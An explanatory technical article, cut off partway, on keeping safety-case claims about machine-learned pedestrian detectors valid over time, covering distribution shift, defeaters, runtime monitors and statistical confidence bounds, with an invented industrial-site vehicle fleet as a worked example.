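# Assuring the Future Behaviour of Learned Sensors in Autonomous Systems

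## Learned sensors, safety cases and why validation goes out of date

A learned sensor is a physical sensor, such as a camera, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), combined with a trained model that interprets its data, for example by detecting a pedestrian ahead. Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and warehouse trucks use these interpretations to steer and brake. A wrong interpretation can kill somebody, so whoever builds or approves the machine needs good grounds for trusting the sensor, both at release and throughout the machine's service life.

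Tests before release supply some of those grounds. In validation, engineers run the sensor on data with known correct answers, under conditions close to its intended use, and count the errors. The result applies to one model, with the hardware in one condition, on one sample of the world, but the vehicle may then operate for ten years.

### What a learned sensor reports, and how engineers score it

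In an invented example, a fleet of driverless vehicles carries materials around a large industrial site, and each vehicle has a forward camera and a model that detects pedestrians. One high-definition frame holds over six million numbers, one per colour channel per pixel. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what typically happens to such a frame. Software evens out the light levels, removes noise and shrinks the image. The object detector then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and labels the box. Other software keeps a running list of the objects with their estimated positions and paths, and the part of the system that decides when to brake uses that list.

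Developers train a pedestrian detector from examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect images, have people label them, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs on those images are close to the labels. They hope the model will also be accurate on images outside the collection.

To score the detector, engineers need the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each test image. Suppose the fleet's engineers test on 10,000 images from the site. In 1,000 of them a pedestrian stands in the vehicle's path, and the other 9,000 show nobody. The detector reports 980 of the pedestrians, misses 20, and raises a false alarm in 70 of the empty images. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic. A real site would need to do far better.)

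| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real pedestrians that the detector reports | 980 / (980 + 20) | 98% |
| Miss rate | share of real pedestrians that it fails to report; one minus recall | 20 / (980 + 20) | 2% |
| Precision | share of its reports that are correct | 980 / (980 + 70) | 93% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all images with a right answer, would mislead here: a detector that never reported anybody would score 90%.

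The model also gives each detection a confidence value, and engineers choose the threshold above which a detection counts. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but raises more false alarms. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, therefore advise quoting recall and precision at the threshold in use, since a safety claim is about the detector as configured. They also explain what counts as a correct box. The usual measure divides the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and 0.5 is a common pass mark. This is looser than it sounds, because a box 41% too large in both dimensions just passes, as does a box of the right size shifted by 18% of its width and height.

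A moving vehicle gets many frames of the same person, so failing to detect them in one frame may do no harm, but failing in every frame may be fatal. Paterson and colleagues allow for this in their worked example, a stop-sign detector that must be right in 95% of frames once the sign is within 80 metres.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators of nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require one.

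A very small piece of the fleet's safety case might be the claim that the detector reports at least 97% of the pedestrians in its path. The evidence is the test report, in which the detector found 980 of 1,000 pedestrians. The argument has to connect this evidence to the claim: the test images came from the same site and the same type of camera, people other than the developers labelled them, and 1,000 pedestrians are enough to support a figure of 97%.

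A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a month of site recordings in which the detector missed 6% of pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, which may still be true. One example is that all the test images date from June. People who write safety cases deliberately record such doubts and answer them with more evidence, a design change or a narrower claim.

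Bloomfield and colleagues list a data distribution that shifts over time among the defeaters for a sensor based on machine learning. Such a shift undercuts the test report even if the report contains no mistakes. Paterson and colleagues argue more generally that the arguments in a safety case hold only while their stated context holds, and the context of a test report includes the period in which the engineers collected the data.

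### What a validation result depends on

Write x for an image, y for the truth about it and h for the function that the model computes. The miss rate is the probability that the model reports nobody, given that a pedestrian is there:

miss rate = P( h(x) = "nobody" | y = "pedestrian" )

The miss rate for pedestrians depends on the model h and on p(x | y = "pedestrian"), the distribution of images of pedestrians that this camera captures at this site. That distribution also depends on the hardware, because a scratched lens produces a different image x of the same scene. Validation estimates the miss rate for the model, camera and site as they were during the test, and any of these can change while the source code stays the same.

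Even the deployed model may differ slightly from the one that passed verification. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that engineers develop with one software library and deploy with a lighter one. The lighter library stores the model's parameters at lower precision to suit the small onboard computer. This can reduce performance, so the engineers repeat the verification on the deployment hardware. A later library update could also reduce performance, and it can happen without the sensor team requesting it.

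Sensor hardware ages even when the learned model is unchanged. *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) gives a clear example from cheap carbon dioxide sensors at Cape Point, whose raw readings a learned model corrects. The researchers applied models trained on earlier data to readings from March to October 2023 and compared the results with 182,000 reference measurements. The errors grew, and the corrected values showed little correlation with the reference, although they were still much better than the raw readings. In the new data, the sensor itself appears to drift. For cameras, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred images and mountings that degrade and let the sensor vibrate.

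The scene a sensor observes can also change over time. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often make the closed-world assumption that training, test and operating data all come from one distribution. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) reports a test of something close to this assumption, using a camera high above a single urban intersection. The researchers trained detectors on images from 2019 and 2020 or on images from 2023, and tested each on both periods. On the 2023 images, the detectors trained on 2023 data did significantly better. This suggests that three years can affect performance even when the location stays the same, but the two sets of images may differ in more than their date, so the comparison is not a clean measurement of ageing.

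### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify such changes by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) has changed. This distribution can be factored as p(x) · p(y|x) or as p(y) · p(x|y), and Hodge and colleagues use both factorisations in their definitions.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Different images arrive, but any given image still has the same correct answer. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The effect on the miss rate can be large even if the test included night images. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test pedestrians appeared in daylight, where the detector missed 9, and 100 in the dark, where it missed 11. That gives the 2% in the report. In December, half the pedestrians on the site appear in the dark. The detector still misses 1% of people by day and 11% by night,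 but its overall miss rate is now 6%.

In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Pedestrians, for example, become more or less common but look the same. Suppose the site closes a footpath, and only 100 images in 10,000 now contain a pedestrian. The detector finds 98 of them and misses 2, so the miss rate stays at 2%. It also raises about 77 false alarms in the 9,900 empty images, and precision falls from 93% to 56%. Bloomfield and colleagues state the general rule that precision depends on the ratio of positive to negative inputs, while recall and the false alarm rate on empty scenes do not. A steady miss rate should not reassure a reviewer much, however, because if the site instead opens a new canteen and foot traffic triples, the number of people missed per week triples too. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the extreme case, in which a class of object appears that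 was absent from the test.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes while, in the pure case, p(x) does not. The same image now has a different correct answer. This happens when the site's safety manager decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians. Hardware changes can also cause it. If the required output is "pedestrian within 15 metres" and a knock tilts the camera by a degree, a person whose feet appear at a given height in the image is now at a different distance, which can make the old answer wrong. Hodge and colleagues likewise list a changed camera angle among the causes of shifts in meaning. Because pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, methods that monitor the images without checking the answers cannot detect it.

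Real changes usually combine several types. Hodge and colleagues mention a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, where the weather, road layout and mix of vehicles all differ.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change, and old faults found late

For a safety case, drift is any change after validation that can alter the sensor's error rate, whether in the hardware, the inputs or what the inputs mean. How fast drift happens matters as much as its type.

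Some drift is sudden. Many thermal cameras rescale their own brightness and contrast, a function known as automatic gain control. In the drone detector tests in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), this function could trigger abrupt failures, in which the contrast changed and the detectors then missed targets. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, name sensor recalibration as one source of drift in thermal systems that run for months, so a maintenance visit can cause a sudden change. On the industrial site, a new contractor whose staff wear dark blue instead of orange would also cause one on its first day.

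Gradual drift, such as dust building up on the lens or the ageing at Cape Point, at least produces a trend that someone could notice.

In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) measured how seasonal change affects person detection, using eight calendar months of video from one fixed thermal camera on a harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. They trained two detectors on February images and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The better detector, YOLOv5, scored 0.79 on January images, 0.49 on April images and 0.48 on August images. Faster R-CNN scored 0.64, 0.26 and 0.32 on the same months. A drop is unsurprising, because the contrast between people and background in thermal images can reverse with the season. Its size should be treated with some caution, because each training set and each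 test month had only 100 frames.

In the Aalborg data, the August images date from 2020 and the February training images from 2021, so camera ageing after training cannot explain the August result. April was on average only about five degrees warmer than February, yet YOLOv5 did almost as badly in April as in August. Temperature and humidity correlated most strongly with performance among the factors the researchers examined, but a site engineer could not have predicted the April score from temperature alone.

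Better detectors have not solved the problem. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that scored entries month by month on the successor to this dataset. Fourteen teams submitted results, and the organisers still found failures that depended on the month. A test spanning a full year can cover much of this seasonal change in advance.

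A fault that was there from the start can look just like drift in an incident log. For example, a detector may never have recognised people who crouch, because its training images contained almost none. If nobody crouches in front of a vehicle for seven months and then a surveyor does, the log shows seven clean months followed by a miss. Engineers can tell the difference by running the released model on a picture of a crouching person, taken with a clean, correctly aligned camera in the weather of the original tests. If the model misses the person, the fault is old. The evidence never supported the claim as well as everyone thought, and every vehicle has carried the risk since its first day. With drift, the original evidence is still sound for the period in which it was gathered. Paterson and colleagues mention a broadly similar real case in a decision-support system for prostate cancer,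 where use in the clinic exposed hazardous conditions that the original hazard analysis had not identified.

The December example is a borderline case of drift. The sensor was already weak in the dark at release, and the test measured that weakness. Darkness then became more common, which counts as drift because the inputs changed after validation. But a reviewer could fairly answer that one dark image in ten was a poor test for a site that works through a northern winter.

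### Whether a frozen model can wear out

A sceptical engineer may object that a frozen model does not wear out. Unlike a brake pad, which loses material at every stop, a file of model parameters is the same, bit for bit, after ten years, and a checksum can confirm it. On this view, the camera needs maintenance like any other hardware, but the model's validation never goes out of date, because if the model fails on an image in year ten, it would have failed on that image on day one.

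The objection that software cannot age is older than learned sensors. In *Software Aging*, Parnas (1994) imagined computer scientists objecting that "mathematics doesn't decay with time", so a program that is wrong in a hundred years must have been wrong when it was written. He replied that this was "true but not really relevant". The first software product he built, in 1960, had aged although nobody had changed it. It would still do its job perfectly if he could find the computer for it, but nobody would use it because users had come to expect more.

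The reply is stronger for a learned sensor. Parnas's old program at least kept doing its original job, but a frozen model can get worse at its own. The claim in the fleet's safety case is about pedestrians on a site, and their miss rate depends on p(x | y = "pedestrian"), the distribution of pedestrian images, which can change even when the model's parameters don't. The frozen model would have failed on the same image on day one, but such images were then absent or appeared once a month, and the miss rate rises as they become more common. The objection therefore holds for failures that were equally common from the start, such as those on crouching surveyors, but not for those that became more common when conditions changed in December.

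A mathematical proof about a frozen model would not guarantee its behaviour on all future inputs. Researchers can prove for some models that the answer stays the same when a particular input changes slightly. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that such a proof covers only inputs close to the chosen one, and that nobody can list all future inputs in advance.

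Part of the objection still holds, because drift follows no fixed schedule. Wear usually increases with use, so a workshop can replace brake pads on a schedule. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on satellite images performed acceptably for about five years on average and drifted significantly only after about six. For some training years, the data ran out before the model got worse. The Aalborg detectors lost between 39% and 60% of their January score on images from April. All these models were frozen, and an engineer could not have told from their age or their unchanged files which test results were still valid. Hodge and colleagues therefore want a safety case to include evidence that the system will keep operating safely for as long as it is deployed, as well as evidence that it was developed properly.

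## Stating the claim about future performance

Engineers often write the claim about a sensor in the present tense, such as "the sensor detects at least 97% of the pedestrians in its path." The claim has no date, so a reviewer cannot tell whether it covers only the week of the test or next winter as well. Engineers can resolve this by making two claims, one about the day of release and one about the time after it.

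### Splitting the claim by time

Bloomfield and colleagues make this split near the top of the argument in their 2021 templates. Their main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. To support it, they first argue that a set of safety requirements covers everything safety demands. They then divide the claim that the system meets those requirements into two claims, one about deployment and one about the future. For the pedestrian detector, the validation results support the deployment claim. The future claim needs other support, such as proof that somebody cleans the cameras and a reason to expect next year's pedestrians to look like those in the test.

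Bloomfield and colleagues call this structure broadly analogous to the three-part safety case in British defence. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA03 Guidance DLSR LSSR* (2017), a code of practice for land systems, divides that case into requirements, design, and operation and support. For operation and support, a project team has to show that it has set limits of use and arranged for maintenance, training, monitoring of safety performance and upkeep of the safety case. It also has to show that it has the resources to keep the system safe through its life.

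The comparison is useful but inexact. Because a project writes the operation part to support acceptance into service, much of it is a check that the right arrangements exist on the day of acceptance. A detector's miss rate can double even with a maintenance contract, a training course and a budget all in place, so the engineers also have to state what level of performance the arrangements will preserve.

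The defence code is more specific than the templates about who is responsible for what. The organisation that buys the system signs a statement that it is safe to operate within a defined envelope, and a sponsor acting for the front-line command signs a statement that users will stay within that envelope. A claim about a sensor's future performance nearly always needs both signatures, because the maker of a system does not control the conditions in which it is used. For example, the maker of the site vehicles cannot stop the site from hiring a contractor whose staff wear dark blue.

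Adelard splits the claim by time in the argument for the whole system. In the separate template for a learned sensor, the claim is only that the sensor has some property P, supported by trials and by how developers built it. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the sensor's future behaviour to another template, which is mostly about making changes safely. Engineers who copy only the sensor template therefore get a claim that doesn't specify a time, and must write the claim about future behaviour themselves.

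In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) criticise the Adelard templates as static and hard to maintain by hand as a system grows. Their framework, developed at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, makes the period after deployment one of three top-level phases, alongside requirements and testing.

### What the York guidance covers

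The first guidance many safety engineers will encounter is SACE and AMLAS, both published by researchers at the University of York. SACE covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers a machine-learned component inside it.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". However, it covers only work done before deployment and excludes the management of safety in operation. The activities meant to support the claim therefore all finish before the system's operational life begins. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage and keeps this limit.

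SACE is most useful here for its guidance on the operating envelope. Developers must define the envelope, check that the definition is right, and choose its level of detail. For an office robot, "doors" is too coarse a category, because lidar may fail to detect a translucent one. The system must also recognise when it is leaving the envelope, often without being able to measure the boundary directly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses the rapid setting of its automatic wipers as a stand-in for the heaviest permitted rain, and a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h but uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h to leave a margin. One reason for such margins is that the sensors that detect the boundary also age and drift.

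Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues introduced AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) lists it among the guidance that applicants may consider for certified British military aircraft. In the 2025 account by Paterson and colleagues, the last stage of AMLAS comes close to a claim about the future. Engineers log the assumptions behind the deployment, including the hardware, the software libraries and the expected inputs, and then claim that a process running throughout the system's life will acceptably manage any violation of those assumptions.

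Paterson and colleagues divide monitoring into online and offline. Online monitoring compares the running component with its safety requirements. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable, such as a site's decision to count scooter riders as pedestrians. They say that how to build monitoring that keeps requirements and evidence valid through life remains an open question. Their claim is also about a process, and the phrase "acceptably manage" doesn't specify a number. The fleet's engineers need both a number for the miss rate and a process that keeps it believable.

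### The fleet's figures

All the figures for the fleet are invented. The fleet has 50 vehicles, each with 200 pedestrian encounters a day, for a total of 10,000. An encounter is one pedestrian entering the zone in which the vehicle must react. The detector misses an encounter if it does not report the pedestrian in time for normal braking. The safety case requires the engineers to show, at 95% confidence, that the detector misses no more than 0.5% of encounters.

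A limit of 0.5% still allows 50 misses a day. The site can accept this only because a miss does not by itself cause a collision. The vehicles drive slowly, and each has a separate short-range laser scanner, with no learned model, that triggers an emergency stop. Bloomfield and colleagues note that conventional components may have to make up for shortfalls in learned ones. Another branch of the safety case has to show that the scanner and the low speed are enough, provided the detector stays within the 0.5% limit.

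In validation, the detector missed 6 of 3,000 independent encounters, or 0.2%. The true rate could be higher, because 3,000 encounters are a sample and the engineers may have been lucky. To find out how much higher, they look for the miss rate p at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance:

Σ (k = 0 to 6) C(3000, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(3000 − k) = 0.05

The left side is the probability of 6 or fewer misses in 3,000 encounters. The solution, a miss rate of about 0.39%, is the upper bound at 95% confidence and is below the limit. At that rate, the engineers would have expected about 12 misses. The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, and 3,000 encounters with the same twenty volunteers would provide much less evidence.

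The detector's earlier miss rate of 2% was for single images. An encounter contains many images, so its miss rate should be lower. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of missing a person in three in a row would be 0.0008%. The measured rate per encounter, 0.2%, is 250 times as high, presumably because whatever hides a person in one image, such as dark clothing against a dark wall, usually hides them in the next.

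So there is good evidence for the claim about the fleet's performance on the day of release. That evidence comes from fewer encounters than the fleet will have in eight hours of continuous operation.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

A weak version of the future claim might read:

> The pedestrian detector has passed validation and will continue to perform reliably. The operator will monitor its performance.

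No result could disprove the claim that a detector will be reliable. If the detector missed 2% of encounters in March, its maker could still call that reliable. To make the claim testable, the engineers have to specify the error measure, its limit, the confidence level, the operating envelope, the period of validity and the assumptions.

The error measure has to specify which cases count. Bloomfield and colleagues give, as a speculative example, the claim that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians "visible for at least one second". That condition excludes people who step out from behind a parked truck, and at higher speeds they may be the people most at risk, so the fleet's definition of an encounter has to include them. One measure is rarely enough. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues also limit false detections to under 1% per frame and require the reported position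 to be within 1.2 metres of the true one. The fleet would write separate claims for false alarms and for position.

A limit on the miss rate must specify the period over which the rate is averaged. Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of encounters in eleven months of the year and 3% in December, with equal traffic in every month. The yearly average is 0.43%, which is within the limit, although the December rate is six times the limit. The fleet's engineers therefore apply the limit to each calendar month.

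A low confidence level is easy to overlook beside a high success rate. In another Adelard example, a detector correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria "with confidence 60%", which is a much weaker statement than the 95% suggests. Even the fleet's 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in which 3,000 encounters were sampled. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of meeting its limit next year, because no sampling formula accounts for changes such as a new contractor or a scratched lens.

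The operating envelope should match a rule that somebody enforces. Bloomfield and colleagues pair the Vitoria claim with a second claim, that the vehicle drives itself only within that city. Paterson and colleagues specify conditions in more detail, with graded levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. If the envelope is defined only as "normal weather", the operator has to decide whether fog is included.

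The period needs an end date. Twelve months is a reasonable first choice for the fleet because it covers each season once. The engineers could defend a shorter period more easily, but a longer one would need evidence about camera ageing that a new fleet doesn't have.

With the assumptions added, the claim becomes:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, detector release 3, on the type of camera and computer used in validation, will miss no more than 0.5% of the fleet's pedestrian encounters in any calendar month. This limit applies on the site's mapped roads, at up to 15 km/h, by day and night, except in snow or when visibility is below 50 metres. Validation supports the limit under test conditions, where the detector missed 6 of 3,000 independent encounters, giving a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.39%. The claim depends on assumptions A1 to A8. If one fails, the claim lapses for the vehicles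 affected until the engineers have reassessed it.

This version can turn out false. If the engineers checked 10,000 encounters from March against the correct answers and found 90 misses, they would have to withdraw it. It also shows that the gap between the upper bound and the limit is only 0.11 percentage points. The test therefore leaves little room for change, and the claim depends mostly on the assumptions.

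### Sources of change and their owners

Bloomfield and colleagues sort the changes that a system must cope with into immediate ones, such as component failures and malicious attacks, medium-term ones, such as security updates, and longer-term ones, such as new legislation. A check has to run often enough to catch a change before it does harm, so a monthly inspection will not protect against mud on a lens. Their categories need some adapting for a sensor. For example, they list calibration among the long-term issues, but a knock from a forklift can spoil it in a second.

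The fleet's list, again invented, gives each source of change an assumption that it could break, a defeater that says how, and an owner.

| Speed | Source of change | Assumption | Defeater | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | Mud or low sun | A1: No vehicle drives at normal speed with over 5% of its image blocked or washed out | Mud covers part of the lens and the vehicle drives on | Fleet operations manager |
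| Seconds to hours | Knock to the camera | A2: Every camera points within 0.5° of its calibrated direction | A knock tilts a camera between inspections | Workshop manager |
| Days to weeks | Software update | A3: Every vehicle runs the validated model and libraries | A security update replaces a library and nobody repeats the tests | Software release manager |
| Days to weeks | New clothing or equipment | A4: People on site look like those in the validation | A contractor's staff arrive in dark blue | Site manager |
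| Days to weeks | More foot traffic | A5: Vehicles average no more than 200 encounters a day | A new canteen triples the foot traffic | Site manager |
| Days to weeks | New definition | A6: "Pedestrian" means what it meant in validation | The site starts to count scooter riders | Site safety manager |
| Months | Winter darkness | A7: The share of encounters in the dark is no higher than in validation | Short days push the share up | Validation engineer |
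| Years | Camera ageing | A8: Every camera's images are at least as sharp as the worst in validation | Lenses on the oldest vehicles turn hazy | Workshop manager |

A5 is meant to limit the number of people missed, because the site accepted a miss rate of 0.5% on the understanding that this meant at most 50 people a day.

The owner should be the person who can prevent the change or learn of it early, who is seldom the author of the safety case. For example, the site manager signs the contract weeks before dark blue overalls first appear in front of a camera. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP13. In-Service Safety Management System*, a safety case should identify the in-service arrangements on which tolerable safety depends, and show that they are in place and effective. The description should also include who is responsible for each part, since many authorities are likely to be involved.

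No list of this kind is complete, but the engineers can search it for gaps. Chen and colleagues examine each phase of a vehicle's life under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. The fleet's table has a gap under "measurement" because it omits changes in how the check images are labelled. If the labelling firm changes its instructions, the measured miss rate can change without any change in the detector.

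### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

A monitor must check some of these assumptions while the vehicle is moving. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor, which they also call "guards".

An environment monitor checks for conditions in which the model is known to perform poorly or which its training did not cover. Large differences are easy to measure. For example, a drone can use a simple photocell to detect when the light is too poor. Detecting subtle differences may require several measurements at once, or a score for how unusual an image is.

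A health monitor checks the model for signs of strain, such as odd patterns of internal activity. One method makes small changes to the most influential parts of an image and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. An answer that changes easily deserves little trust. Bloomfield and colleagues apply "health" to the machine-learning system's internal state, which does not obviously cover a dirty or crooked camera. Since a learned sensor includes its hardware, it makes sense to extend the term to the camera.

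A behaviour monitor checks inputs and outputs against limits they should never break. For instance, a detection of a pedestrian crossing the site at 60 km/h is probably an error.

| Source of change | Kind of monitor | What it could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud or low sun | Health (camera) for mud; environment for sun | Image areas that stay fixed as the vehicle moves; the sun's angle | A thin film of dirt |
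| Knock to the camera | Health (camera) | Position of known landmarks in the image | A tilt where no landmark is in view |
| Software update | Health (model) | Checksums of the model and libraries at start-up | A changed file outside the checked list |
| New clothing or equipment | Environment | Difference between current and validation images | A small person in an otherwise familiar scene |
| More foot traffic | Behaviour | Daily count of reported pedestrians | Extra people whom the detector also misses |
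| New definition | None | The site's own change notices | A change that nobody announces |
| Winter darkness | Environment | Light level at each reported encounter | Encounters in the dark that the detector misses |
| Camera ageing | Health (camera) | Sharpness of a fixed target at the depot | Haze that appears only against the sun |

Behaviour monitors are weakest against the failure that matters most here, which is the detector missing a person. The detector then outputs "nobody", which is also its correct output for most of the day. Bloomfield and colleagues note more generally that a model's answers can change erratically while all staying within the permitted limits, in which case the monitor does not react.

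Monitors also share weaknesses with the sensor they check. If both depend on the same camera, one fault can disable both. In the Adelard example, the monitors contain no machine learning, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. That works for a photocell or a checksum, but comparing this month's clothing with the validation images is much harder without machine learning. A4 therefore has the least dependable monitor in the table, and the site manager's early warning matters most there. Monitors can also go out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues list this as a defeater and note that a confidence score learned together with the model needs a new threshold whenever the model changes.

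### Common faults in future claims

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP815 Element 7* (2026) calls for project teams to evaluate the risks before they extend a system's life or the scope of its use. If the original claim has no expiry date, continued use never counts as an extension, so nothing prompts the evaluation. The fleet's weak claim could still be in use in 2036, based on 3,000 encounters from before its release.

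Unchecked assumptions are harder to spot because a long list of assumptions looks careful. In the Adelard notation, an assumption is a claim asserted without justification. Every argument needs some, so making them is not a fault in itself, but an assumption about next year can become false after the review. Each one therefore needs a named check with a frequency and a result that counts as failure. For A5, the site manager could check every Monday how the average number of encounters compares with the figure of 200, allowing for the people whom the detector misses. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly suggest periodic reviews of hazard logs and incident reports for the whole system, to see whether assumptions about the frequency of hazards still hold.

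The sentence "we will monitor performance" describes an intention, but it often appears where the evidence should be. The Adelard template for monitors requires engineers to show that the monitor detects when the system may be leaving its permitted envelope, and that an effective recovery action follows. They also have to consider a monitor that reacts too readily, since a vehicle that brakes hard at every puddle is dangerous too. For mud on the lens, usable evidence would be a trial in which mechanics dirty the cameras of ten vehicles by day and by night, and record how many vehicles slow down and how long each one takes. Until someone runs that trial, the safety case should list the mud monitor as an open defeater to A1.

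## Working out how far past evidence supports the future claim

The fleet's claim for 2027 rests on a test in which the detector missed 6 of 3,000 pedestrian encounters. The upper bound of 0.39% calculated from this result is based on the assumptions that every encounter had the same chance of a miss and that the outcome of one gave no information about the next. Neither assumption is quite true of a pedestrian detector, and how well the test result supports the 2027 claim depends largely on how far they are from true.

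### What a constant rate and independent trials hide

The assumption of a constant rate hides the mix of situations. As in the earlier December example, the miss rate is an average over the situations the detector meets, weighted by how often each occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines the error rate of a classifier in this way:

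λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Working out λ requires these frequencies as well as a list of the situations that could occur, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that an operational profile needs both.

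Treating encounters as independent can overstate the evidence when the same people appear repeatedly. For example, 20 volunteers might each walk in front of a vehicle 150 times. If outcomes for the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 149 × 0.05, or 8.45. The 3,000 encounters are then equivalent to about 355 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to roughly 1%, twice the limit.

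More testing of the same kind may not help. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) modelled tests of a nuclear protection system, allowing one failure to make another more likely. They considered a hypothetical assessor who thought there was a 5% chance that successive test outcomes were positively correlated. As tests without failure accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the software rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

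A very long run of tests without a failure starts to suggest that the tests were all alike. Even a good system should eventually fail in a long enough run of varied tests, but it may never fail if the tests keep repeating one easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports cases in which a system with no failures earns less confidence than one that has had some. These results assume the worst case among the possibilities the assessor has not ruled out, so they are not forecasts. But they explain why 100,000 encounters in dry June daylight would be weak evidence for a claim about the whole of 2027.

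### Recalculating the miss rate for a different mix

The fleet's engineers can at least stop treating day and night as the same. Split by condition, the validation results are:

| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,700 | 3 | 0.11% | 0.29% |
| Night | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Both | 3,000 | 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% |

Night encounters made up 10% of the test. If they rise to 40% in December, the expected miss rate becomes

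0.6 × 0.11% + 0.4 × 1.0% = 0.47%

At 10,000 encounters a day, the sensor would miss about 47 a day instead of 20, even though its performance in each condition is unchanged. The expected miss rate is still just within the 0.5% limit, which it would reach if night encounters rose to 44% of the total.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem than the expected rate. Only 300 encounters took place at night, and 3 misses in 300 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.6%, which would put the December rate at about 1.1%, over twice the limit. More night data would reduce this uncertainty only slowly. Even if the engineers knew that the day rate was exactly 0.11%, and the true night rate was 1%, they would need more than 40,000 checked night encounters to show with 95% confidence that the December mix stays within the limit. The claim therefore depends on assumption A7, that the share of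 encounters in the dark is no higher than in validation. A month with 40% night encounters violates A7, so the validation results cannot support the claim for that month.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures how far the mix of conditions has moved as half the sum of the absolute changes in each condition's share. For the fleet, the day share falls by 0.3 and the night share rises by 0.3, so the measure is 0.3. It ranges from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap. A large value does not necessarily mean more risk, because the detector may do equally well in all the affected conditions. In the paper's example with four types of scenario, changed exposure alone lowers overall success from 96.2% to 94.25%, which means about 50% more failures. A monitor that checks only the sensor's statistics might not detect the change.

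Someone therefore has to count encounters by condition. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that adds each new observation to the running totals, and recommends pooling the counts from all the systems in use. Pooling reduces the error due to chance. One site vehicle has 200 encounters a day, so its daily estimate of the share that happen at night is typically off by 3 or 4 percentage points. With 50 vehicles, the pooled estimate is typically off by about half a point.

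Running totals react slowly, however. If 10% of encounters occur at night for eleven months and 40% in December, the total at the end of the year puts the night share at only 12.5%. As with the miss rate, the fleet's engineers should work month by month. (If they look every week and act on what they see, they also need a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks.)

### Keeping a separate estimate for each condition

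In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating envelope into situations, such as "rain, night", and count successes and failures in each. The evidence can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the model runs on live data without affecting the vehicle. They then combine the results into one overall estimate, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

The calculation uses subjective logic, a form of probability that attaches an explicit uncertainty to each estimate. With r detections and s misses, and no prior leaning either way, the estimated recall and the uncertainty u are:

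recall = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the method estimates recall as 0.5, with an uncertainty u of 1. If the vehicle cannot tell which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is a 0.8 probability that a miss occurred in rain, the method adds 0.8 to the count of misses in rain and 0.2 to the count in dry conditions.

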